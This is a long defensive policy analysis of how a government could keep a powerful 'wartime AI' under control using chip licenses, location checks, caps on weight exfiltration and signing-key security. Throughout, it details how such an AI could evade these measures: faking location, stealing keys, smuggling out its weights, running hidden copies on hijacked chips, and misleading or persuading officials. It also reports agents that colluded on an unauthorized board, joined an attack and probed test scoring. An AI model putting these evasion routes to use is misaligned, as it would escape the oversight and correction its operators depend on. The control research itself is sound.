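*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the arithmetic to real network timings. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka in about 9.3 milliseconds, so it is within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly not in China. A chip in Shanghai takes about 48 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 km. That circle includes Japan and much of China, so officials would have to investigate further.

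### What the host can change

The AI can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one shows very little about where it is. Replies can be slow even when nobody delays them, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

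Some location systems treat a slow reply as evidence of distance, so an attacker can fake a computer's location by delaying its replies. IAPS cites research from 2010 in which this moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The attacker needed to control only the computer's network replies, and the wartime AI would have that control. The remedy is to treat any reply slower than a set limit as a failed check.

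The AI might also use a faster route, such as a radio or laser link through air or space, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 km a second. A chip with such a link could answer within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away. The authority could use this higher speed in its formula, but IAPS's experiments suggested that chips in permitted places might then fail the check more than half the time, because ordinary internet connections are too slow. Using a landmark closer to the chip would help more.

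Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how much nearby landmarks narrow down a machine's location. For a rented machine whose provider said it was in Sofia, timings to 30 landmarks gave a circle 3,168 km in radius, too wide to rule out Reykjavik. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, they used 169 landmarks around the world and discarded one that gave a physically impossible result. The nearest landmark replied in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of it.

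A circle of that radius is almost as large as Slovenia. Officials couldn't search every building in it, but few buildings would have enough power and cooling for thousands of AI chips. The government could narrow the search by putting its own landmark inside each data center before the handover. Petrie and colleagues note that a landmark very close to the chip could give a very precise location. To detect a move of 100 km, the landmark would have to reject any reply that took a millisecond or more, so the chip would need to sign its replies quickly.

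### Keys and landmarks

A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark. If the AI extracted the key, it could put a copy on an ordinary computer next to the landmark, and that computer would answer on time wherever the chip was. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks made by the chip itself.

Nobody has published a way to extract an Nvidia chip's identity key. Each chip has its own key, so hiding 500 chips by physical attack would take 500 successful extractions. Without the keys, the AI could still relay messages through a computer near the landmark, but that computer would have to get each signature from the real chip. The relay would therefore save no time unless its link was faster than the formula assumed.

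This protection disappears if the host can sign for the chip. An anonymous implementation note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that most AI accelerators can't run the network exchange themselves, so the host's main processor does it for them. The note recommends that the processor pass on only messages the accelerator has signed. If the accelerator's key were stored in the host's ordinary memory, the wartime AI could copy it without opening a server.

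Another idea is to recognize a chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel have many parts of a chip try to increase a shared counter at once, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. In small tests, this identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Alpay and Alpay instead map how long each part of a chip takes to reach different areas of memory. On one card under full load, the map barely changed over six hours.

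No published test has tried either method against an opponent like the wartime AI. Alpay and Alpay designed theirs to catch a dishonest cloud provider, but their landmarks timed replies from the server's network connection, while a separate program measured the chip. An AI that administers the server handles both results, so it might answer the landmarks from one machine and send the fingerprint of a chip located elsewhere. To prevent this, the verifier would have to time a fresh fingerprint that the host could neither predict nor imitate.

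The landmarks must also be where the authority thinks they are and report accurate times. They are ordinary servers, so a capable AI might take them over, as AI systems have already done with whole simulated company networks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km. Having landmarks time one another can expose some false reports. The government should also spread them among several owners and give the AI no role in running them.

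None of this would be expensive for a government. IAPS originally thought several dozen landmarks could cover the whole world, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost higher, at under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The annual range matches the estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s using rented Google servers. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be working in about a year, and a government that only had to watch a few of its own sites would need far fewer landmarks.

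### Satellites, cell towers and inspectors

Satellite positioning is much more precise, usually to within 3 to 100 meters. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often can't get through a data center's walls. Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to fake. IAPS describes a demonstration, costing about $200, in which researchers broadcast false signals to a receiver. If the receiver reported its coordinates through the host, the wartime AI could change them without a transmitter.

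Cell towers can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 meters in most cities, but the chip would need an antenna, and IAPS considers cellular protocols insecure. Signed satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, would be harder to forge, but an attacker might still record and replay a genuine one. Even a perfect receiver would give only its own position, so someone could leave it in place and move the chip.

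Inspectors can check the chips in person, without using the AI's network, and they don't have to count every one. If the AI had moved 500 of the 10,000 chips, a random sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The government would have to draw the sample from its own purchase records and give the AI no warning, or the AI might have the chosen chips brought back before the inspection.

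People can deceive inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and showed the replicas to inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An AI that could hire people might arrange something similar.

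Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. Inspectors should run that check on their own computer. Video inspections are cheaper, but an AI could fabricate the footage. Unexpected instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack, would make the footage harder to fake.

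Inspections also tend to cover places that someone has declared. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on known facilities. If the AI had rented another building through a shell company, inspectors at the original data center would learn that chips were missing but not where they had gone.

### Nvidia's tracking software

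Nvidia already sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. According to TRT World, it estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and it uses the chip's confidential-computing functions. The customer installs a small monitoring program on the servers that contain the chips, and the program sends data on the chips' health, settings and use to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia (2026) has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it does. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can't turn a chip off.

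Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring it for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using it. Under the wider requirement of November 30, some foreign cloud companies specializing in AI will have to use the service to show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 data center chips, CBS News reported. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

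Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company also hasn't given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits.

An AI that administers the host could stop the agent, change the data it sends, or replace it with a modified version. But it couldn't forge a chip's signature on a fresh nonce without the key, or make that signature arrive sooner than physics allows. If Nvidia's servers time a reply signed by the chip, Fleet Intelligence could still provide useful evidence of where the chips are. But if they time only a reply from the agent, the AI could run a copy of the agent in the approved building and move the chips elsewhere.

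TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence includes cryptographic attestation for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If the wartime fleet consists of H100s, the government should treat reports from the service's software agent as statements by the AI. The government could build its own check instead, since the H100 can sign a report without Fleet Intelligence.

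### What a location is good for

Even a sound location check can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method gives no information while chips are in transit or in storage. The wartime AI could also leave its chips running and block the landmarks' messages. The government should therefore send someone to look as soon as a group of chips stops responding. A truck traveling at 80 km an hour could take a server about 80 km from its last confirmed position before the next check if checks are hourly, and more than 1,900 km if they are daily.

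Ignoring a location check has no consequence for the AI unless someone acts on the missing reply. One response would be to renew a chip's license only if the chip has sent a recent, fast reply, so that a hidden chip would eventually stop working. IAPS describes a stricter version called region locking, in which a chip disables itself if nobody can verify its location. Both methods depend on the same license or shutdown mechanism that the AI may be trying to defeat.

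Location checks are most useful for directing people to the right building, where they can cut the power without the AI's cooperation. They would therefore help the wartime government even though the software has no off-switch, particularly if the chips were spread over many sites. The Chip Security Act could give other governments' chips a similar check.

But a location check shows only where the chips are, and the AI can leave them. All 10,000 chips could answer from the correct building every hour while the AI copied its weights over the network to chips somewhere else.

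## Could it move to chips without a license check?

Even a perfect off-switch stops only the chip that contains it. If the AI copied its weights to a data center with no license checks before its last license ran out, it would keep running there, and destroying the original 10,000 chips wouldn't stop it.

### What a move would take

The AI would need a readable copy of its weights and a way to send them out of the network. It would also need enough compatible chips at the other end, and someone to supply electricity and money for as long as the copy ran. In the wartime case it probably has the weights already, since it administers the servers that load them.

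The size of the weights determines most of the rest. Take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte. That is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is unremarkable for a data center, would carry it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband, it would take 22 hours. Even the slower transfer fits within a one-day license, and the AI wouldn't have to wait for renewals to stop before starting it.

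An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 13 H100s. The copy would also need memory for the text it was working on, so a more realistic minimum is two standard servers with 16 chips between them. If the AI stored each parameter in half a byte, which would somewhat reduce the quality of its output, it could fit on a single server with eight chips.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) give a rough idea of what chips cost to rent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 an hour per H100. Anthropic later agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, which is at most about $6 an hour per H100. At those prices, renting 16 H100s would cost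 between $280,000 and $800,000 a year.

If the AI took over someone's chips instead of renting them, the owner would pay for the power. Sixteen H100s draw up to 11 kilowatts, and a data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The total would be up to about 22 kilowatts, which is about what 18 American homes use.

Sixteen chips would keep the AI running, but with 0.16% of the computing power it had in the war. Renting replacements for all 10,000 chips would cost at least $175 million a year. A license that forces the AI to leave its chips is therefore useful even if the AI keeps running elsewhere.

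### Running a copy and training a successor

The move would set the AI back even further if it wanted to train a more capable successor. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the wartime fleet could repeat GPT-4's training in about 58 days, while sixteen chips would need 99 years.

Training a successor to a leading model of 2026 would probably take much more computing than training GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 the five leading developers each used the equivalent of 615,000 to 1.7 million H100s. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training. Training also needs fast links among thousands of chips, so they are usually kept in one place, but separate copies of a finished model can run in different countries and exchange only messages.

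An AI that had escaped to a few rented servers could keep working long before it could train a full successor. It could train its existing weights further, which takes far less computing than training a successor from scratch, or it could earn or steal money for more chips. To train a successor from scratch, it would need control of a large data center for weeks or months, and the data center's owners would probably notice.

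### How many chips have no license check?

Nobody yet sells an AI chip that stops working when a license runs out, so for now the world's entire stock is available in principle. Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. According to the headline of a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach the equivalent of about 52 million H100s by the end of 2026.

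Sales figures lead to a similar estimate. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so chipmakers added about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, chipmakers would add another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million.

The figure of 50 million is approximate. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one newer chip can count as several. Its database covers five large designers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. But even if the true stock were half as large, the wartime fleet would make up only 1/2,500 of it.

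Some of these chips would suit the AI better than others. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the total, and most of the rest are Google's and Amazon's, which need different software. An AI that is good at programming could probably adapt, but it might not have to, because about 3.6 million Nvidia H100s and closely related H200s had been sold by the end of 2024, according to the same data.

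Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about 72% of what chipmakers have sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If those shares still hold, the equivalent of some 14 million H100s is in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. The central figure would be enough to run about 41,000 copies of the AI, and owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to report an intrusion to an American agency.

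If every new chip had a working license check from the end of 2026, some of the world's computing power would still lack one. The table shows how much, both if the total stock kept growing 2.6 times a year and if growth slowed to 1.5 times a year. It does not account for chips wearing out.

| Years after the rule starts | Share without a check, fast growth | Share without a check, slow growth | Stock without a check (H100-equivalents) |
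|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 million |
| 1 | 38% | 67% | 50 million |
| 2 | 15% | 44% | 50 million |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | 50 million |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 50 million |

The falling share matters for an AI trying to match the leading developers, because soon only chips with a check could provide that much computing power. But an AI trying to survive needs only 16 chips, and the last column falls only as old chips wear out or their owners scrap them. AI chips generally last several years, and Epoch AI thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still in use.

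The rule could not start that soon, either, since Petrie and Aarne expected redesigning the chips to take one to four years. If the rule were delayed by two years and the number of chips kept growing at the faster rate, about 340 million H100-equivalents would lack a license check. That growth may not last, since spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would leave fewer unlicensed chips, but they would take longer to become a small minority.

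One company in Taiwan makes almost all new AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a rule for them would have an obvious place to start. China makes some of its own. Governments would also need a way to confirm that new chips contained the mechanism. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives that step its lowest rating for technical readiness, which means it lacks even a working prototype.

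Adding a check to chips that people already own, as Petrie's firmware license would, is the only quick way to reduce the number of unlicensed chips and not just their share. An AI that moved to one of those chips would then have to defeat the check before it could run for long. However, the check would depend on owners installing it, which smugglers would not do.

### What AI systems have done so far

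AISI, the British institute that runs the cyber ranges, also tests models on individual tasks needed for self-replication, which means copying themselves to new computers and continuing to run there. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI cautioned that the tests were simplified and that a model that passed them might still fail under real conditions.

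A real move would require every stage to succeed in turn. If there were four stages and the AI had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But an AI with host privilege could often retry a failed stage, and the models in those tests are older than the ones that took over whole simulated company networks in 2026.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that AI systems have shown they can copy weights to external servers. It also lists acquiring outside resources without authorization as a warning sign that people are losing control of an AI. Its evidence combines controlled experiments with incidents in real use, so it doesn't establish that any AI has escaped and kept itself running on the internet.

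The most serious real incident so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

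The agents reached another company's computers, but their model stayed on the chips where OpenAI was running it, so OpenAI could still stop the agents by stopping those chips. The wartime AI would also have to get a terabyte of weights out and then keep a copy running somewhere.

The incident is still relevant because the agents found a way out of a network meant to contain them, and people took so long to understand what had happened. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says it didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. An AI with a fast connection could have sent out its weights hundreds of times in that week.

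### Keeping the weights in

The simplest defense is to limit how fast data can leave. To make a one-terabyte transfer take a year, the government would have to cap outgoing traffic at about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or a quarter of a megabit a second. That is still enough for some 450 million words a day, so orders and reports would fit easily. Incoming traffic, such as drone video, could stay unlimited. The cap would mainly hinder work that sends out large files, including backups and transfers between data centers.

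The AI configures the network, so the cap would have to be in equipment that only human staff could change. It would also have to limit the combined traffic from all the AI's sites. If the chips were spread over ten data centers, each with its own cap, the AI could send a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 36 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve that time. Even if a cap made the transfer take a year, a two-year war would give the AI time to get the weights out, perhaps hidden in ordinary encrypted messages. The government could make this harder by allowing traffic only to known recipients and reading a sample of it.

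A cap on network traffic wouldn't stop a technician from carrying a copy of the AI out of the building. A memory card can hold a terabyte, and the AI writes the work orders for replacing failed drives, so it could have a drive containing its weights removed. To prevent this, staff would have to destroy old drives on site and search people as they left.

Another defense is for the developer to encrypt the weights, so that the host can store and copy the file but only approved devices can decrypt it. The developer releases the key only in a form that those devices can unlock, using secrets that never leave them. Petrie and colleagues propose this as one use of FlexHEG's guarantee processor, which would encrypt weights before they left the enclosure, possibly so that only specific other devices could read them. They were thinking of thieves and of foreign customers who might remove a model's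 safeguards, but the same encryption would hinder an AI trying to move itself to other chips.

Device-bound weights would strongly complement a chip license if every approved device also had a license check, because the AI could then run only on chips that the authority could stop. But Barnett and colleagues list models that run only on specific hardware among the least developed measures. They rate more conventional security for weights one level higher, as feasible with significant effort.

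Keeping weights secret is also a harder task than enforcing licenses. An AI that defeats the license check on one chip has freed one chip. But an AI that extracts readable weights from one device can use them on any suitable chip in the world, and no later repair will get them back. If each of the 10,000 devices had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of giving up the weights, the chance that at least one would do so is

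1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Today's confidential computing allows weaker versions of this, in which the key that decrypts the weights is released only to a server whose attestation report shows it is running approved software. Researchers forged such reports with Fabricked and BadFuse, and an AI that could do the same might get the key sent to a server where it could read the weights.

The developer that trained the AI probably has a readable copy of its weights too, which the AI could try to steal. The AI could also send out many examples of its own answers to train another model to imitate it. The imitation would probably be weaker, and training it would take computing power outside the fleet. But encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the AI is only useful if its answers can leave the chips.

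### Checks where the copy would run

If the weights do get out, the remaining defenses depend on whoever owns the chips they are copied to. Renting chips would be the least conspicuous option, because running an AI model on someone else's hardware is ordinary business. Most of the largest chip owners are cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

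Cloud companies could check who their customers are and where the money comes from, as banks do. A few companies own most of the chips, so rules for them would cover much of the market. But checks meant to catch large training runs would miss an order for 16 chips. The AI could also have a person or a shell company sign the contract. In the tests that Socket described, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities, though for a different purpose. If the large companies became strict, the AI could try smaller ones or people who resell access.

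If the AI broke into someone else's chips, their owner would have a reason to look for the problem. Computing power was scarce in 2026, and Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. A university with 64 chips would soon notice if a copy of the AI took over 16 of them, but a company with 100,000 might not. The copy would use only 0.016% of the site's electricity, and an AI with administrator control could list the two servers containing those 16 chips as awaiting repair. Owners would be more likely to find the copy if they compared power use and network traffic with their billing records, using systems that the server's administrator couldn't alter.

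Owners would have to find every copy of the AI to stop it. Suppose they have a 10% chance each week of discovering and shutting down any given copy. A single copy would have about a 6% chance of lasting half a year. If the AI started with 20 copies in 20 unrelated places, the chance that at least one would last that long is about 74%, even if the AI never replaced lost copies. The 20 copies would occupy 320 chips. Owners could improve their odds by sharing what they found, because the copies would probably use similar software and contact one another.

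The best time to act is in the first hours after a leak, when there may be only one copy and a network record of where it went. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful weights reach malicious users or the public, it becomes very hard to prevent their use. A copy on 16 borrowed chips would have little of the fleet's computing power, but it could still write to the officials who decide whether to renew the fleet's licenses.

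## Could it get licenses from the people or keys that issue them?

Every license check described so far tests whether a license for the chip was signed with the signing key, so better hardware wouldn't stop an AI that had the key. Even if engineers had proved that every one of Petrie's security blocks follows its specification, the AI could sign a license for each block, and each block would accept its license as specified.

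The AI could get valid licenses by stealing the key or by breaking into the computers that issue them. It could also give officials false information so that they renew a license by mistake, or get them to renew one knowingly.

### Signing keys that companies have lost

Nvidia learned on February 23, 2022 that hackers had broken into its network, according to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). The hackers, a group called Lapsus$, leaked two certificates that identify Windows software as Nvidia's. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2022) said the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but warned that criminals might still use them to pass off malicious code as the company's. Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, and malware signed with them soon appeared.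 None of these accounts suggests that the hackers got the keys Nvidia uses to sign firmware for its chips.

Microsoft lost a more powerful key. A hacking group linked to China used it to sign its own login tokens, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation. The tokens should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let them open business and government accounts too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

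The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began, through an alert that its own staff had written. Microsoft invalidated the key nine days later. It investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key but had not confirmed any of them when the Board finished its review. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), Microsoft had written that the key most probably came from a file saved after a system crash. It added a correction in March 2024 because it had never found such a file containing the key.

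Some keys leak because nobody treats them as secret. Binarly's *PKfail* reported in 2024 that hundreds of products relied on a test key from the firmware company AMI as the master key for Secure Boot. Manufacturers had shipped these keys even though some copies were labeled "DO NOT TRUST." The secret half of one such key leaked in 2023, and anyone who had it could get past Secure Boot on an affected machine by changing the list of approved software. CERT/CC advised owners to install updated firmware from the manufacturer, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test key.

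In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) describe an even simpler mistake. AMD had protected updates to its processors' microcode, the instructions that control how a processor carries out each operation, with an example key printed in a public technical standard. Google's researchers used that key to forge updates that the processors accepted. The attack required administrator control of the machine, which the wartime AI would have. AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode for its EPYC and Ryzen processors.

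A licensing authority could avoid many of these mistakes, because it would have one narrow job and could build its systems from scratch. But a stolen key would be much harder to cancel than Microsoft's was. Microsoft's own servers checked the login tokens, so the company could make them reject the old key. The chips check licenses themselves, and the AI controls what reaches them, so it could block an instruction to reject the stolen key.

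In Petrie's firmware design, the authority could replace its public key with a firmware update, but the AI might not install it. In his circuit design, the public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can swap in a different one, but the authority can't replace it after a theft either. Leaked keys for Intel's Boot Guard, another start-up check, have caused a similar lasting problem. A ransomware gang released four of them in 2023, affecting 116 devices from the manufacturer MSI, and other leaks exposed more. Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked keys, because a hash identifying the key is fused into each machine and can't easily be changed.

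### Protecting the key

Petrie recommends keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally so the key never has to leave it. This makes the key hard to copy, but the module will still sign whatever an authorized computer sends it, so an AI that broke into the issuing system could get valid licenses without copying the key. AI models have already broken into simulated office networks.

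If the module signed 1,000 licenses a second, an AI with access to it could get a year's supply of weekly licenses for the fleet, about 520,000, in under nine minutes. The module should therefore refuse to sign more than one week's licenses in any week, and each chip should cap the total allowance it can build up. The AI would then gain only a week at a time and would have to keep its access to the issuing system to get more.

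Petrie also suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign a license. For example, a government could give keys to five offices and require signatures from any three. If the AI had a 10% chance of getting each office's signature, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three.

The calculation fails if the offices share a weakness. Five modules of the same model might all have the same flaw, and one contractor might maintain all five. The final check also has to require three signatures. If one server collects the offices' approvals and then signs with a single key, the AI only needs to take over that server.

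Petrie's other defense is to use different keys for different batches of chips. If ten keys each covered 1,000 chips, a thief with one key could license only a tenth of the fleet, though that would still be enough to run about 62 copies of the AI at 16 chips each. Separate keys also help only if each batch of chips rejects the other batches' keys. Microsoft's consumer key worked on government accounts because its software didn't make a similar distinction. Matrosov and Pagani add that more keys are harder to track and secure.

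### If the keys are destroyed

If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all chips that depended on it would stop when their licenses ran out, and those with the public key in their wiring would never run again.

The wartime AI would have little reason to do this to its own chips, but it could threaten to if the same key also licensed chips in hospitals and factories. The government's enemy would have a stronger motive, since destroying a few modules could disable the whole fleet. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, and officials might also want a stock of licenses signed in advance or an emergency key that needs fewer signatures, but the AI could try to steal any of these.

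A quorum involves the same tradeoff. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for experts in codes, held an online election that needed keys from all three trustees to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot relayed an Ars Technica report that the association would switch to requiring two of the three keys. That protects better against loss, but two dishonest trustees could then decrypt the votes without the third.

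The table shows the tradeoff for licenses, assuming the AI has a 10% chance of getting each office's signature, each office has a 5% chance of losing its key, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance the AI gets enough | Chance the authority can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

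Requiring three of five keys does well on both measures, but a government that had just lost a key in wartime might lower the requirement in a hurry. Microsoft similarly dropped a safeguard in 2021, when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the stolen key, created in 2016 and due to be retired in March 2021, would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.

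### False reports to the people who sign

The AI wouldn't need any keys if the officials who held them believed they should renew the license. Much of what those officials know about the fleet and the war may come from the AI. It could exaggerate an enemy threat, leave out an incident, or describe time spent studying the license check as routine maintenance. Officials couldn't use attestation to check its claims about the enemy, because attestation shows what software a server loaded.

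An exercise by the research organization RAND suggests that a false report about who carried out an attack could change how officials respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. If the wartime AI attacked the licensing authority and left evidence pointing to the enemy, officials might conclude that they needed the AI even more.

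A quorum does little against this kind of deception. If all five offices rely on the same briefing, and it has a 10% chance of fooling its readers, the AI's chance of getting three signatures rises from 0.9% back to 10%. The offices need separate sources for the most important facts, such as reports from human commanders, and at least one office should have staff whose job is to argue against renewal.

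### Could it persuade trained officials?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

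The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000. After practicing against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, still about four points less than that AI.

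In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference between them.

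These results apply only partly to licensing officials. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and changing an opinion by 13 points is a much smaller step than signing a license against orders. An official would have advisers, legal duties and time to check claims, and would know that an AI wanted the renewal. Expertise may not help much, though, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

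The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But the wartime AI could make its case again before every weekly renewal. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

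In other ways, the experiments may understate the risk. Their AI had only 14 minutes with people who didn't know it, while the wartime AI might have given the same officials good advice for two years. It could also offer favors or make threats. And it might not have to persuade many people. If two of the five offices already favored renewal, the AI would need to persuade only one of the other three. With a 20% chance of persuading each, it would succeed 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time.

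The simplest protection is to bar the people who sign licenses from talking to the AI. If they need information from it, other staff could ask the questions and pass back short written answers. The experiments suggest that this would remove much of the AI's advantage over human persuaders, though an AI limited to short, slow messages still did as well as a coached champion debater. The AI could also try to reach the signers through their aides, families or the press.

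### Officials who need the AI

Petrie suggests that domestic regulators or a group of countries could decide whether to renew, but he leaves the question open. In the wartime case, the officials deciding might fully understand the danger and still renew, because the AI runs the country's air defenses and nobody else can take over quickly.

Short licenses can make this worse by dividing one large decision into many small ones. Suppose revoking the license would leave a gap in the country's defenses with a 5% chance of disaster, while each weekly renewal carries a 0.5% chance that the AI becomes impossible to remove. Renewing looks safer every week, but after a year of renewals the total risk is 1 − 0.995⁵² ≈ 23%. The government would do better to decide in advance when it will stop renewing, and until then to keep enough people trained to take over the AI's work.

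Fear of a rival can have the same effect after the war. If a neighboring country also relies on an AI for its defense, neither government will want to give up its own first. They could agree to revoke both AIs' licenses on the same day, but each would need a reliable way to check that the other had done so.

The default when offices can't agree also matters. If three of five offices must sign a renewal, a deadlock stops the chips. But a nervous government might reverse the rule, so that licenses renew automatically unless three offices object. A deadlock would then keep the AI running, so the AI would only have to keep the offices divided.

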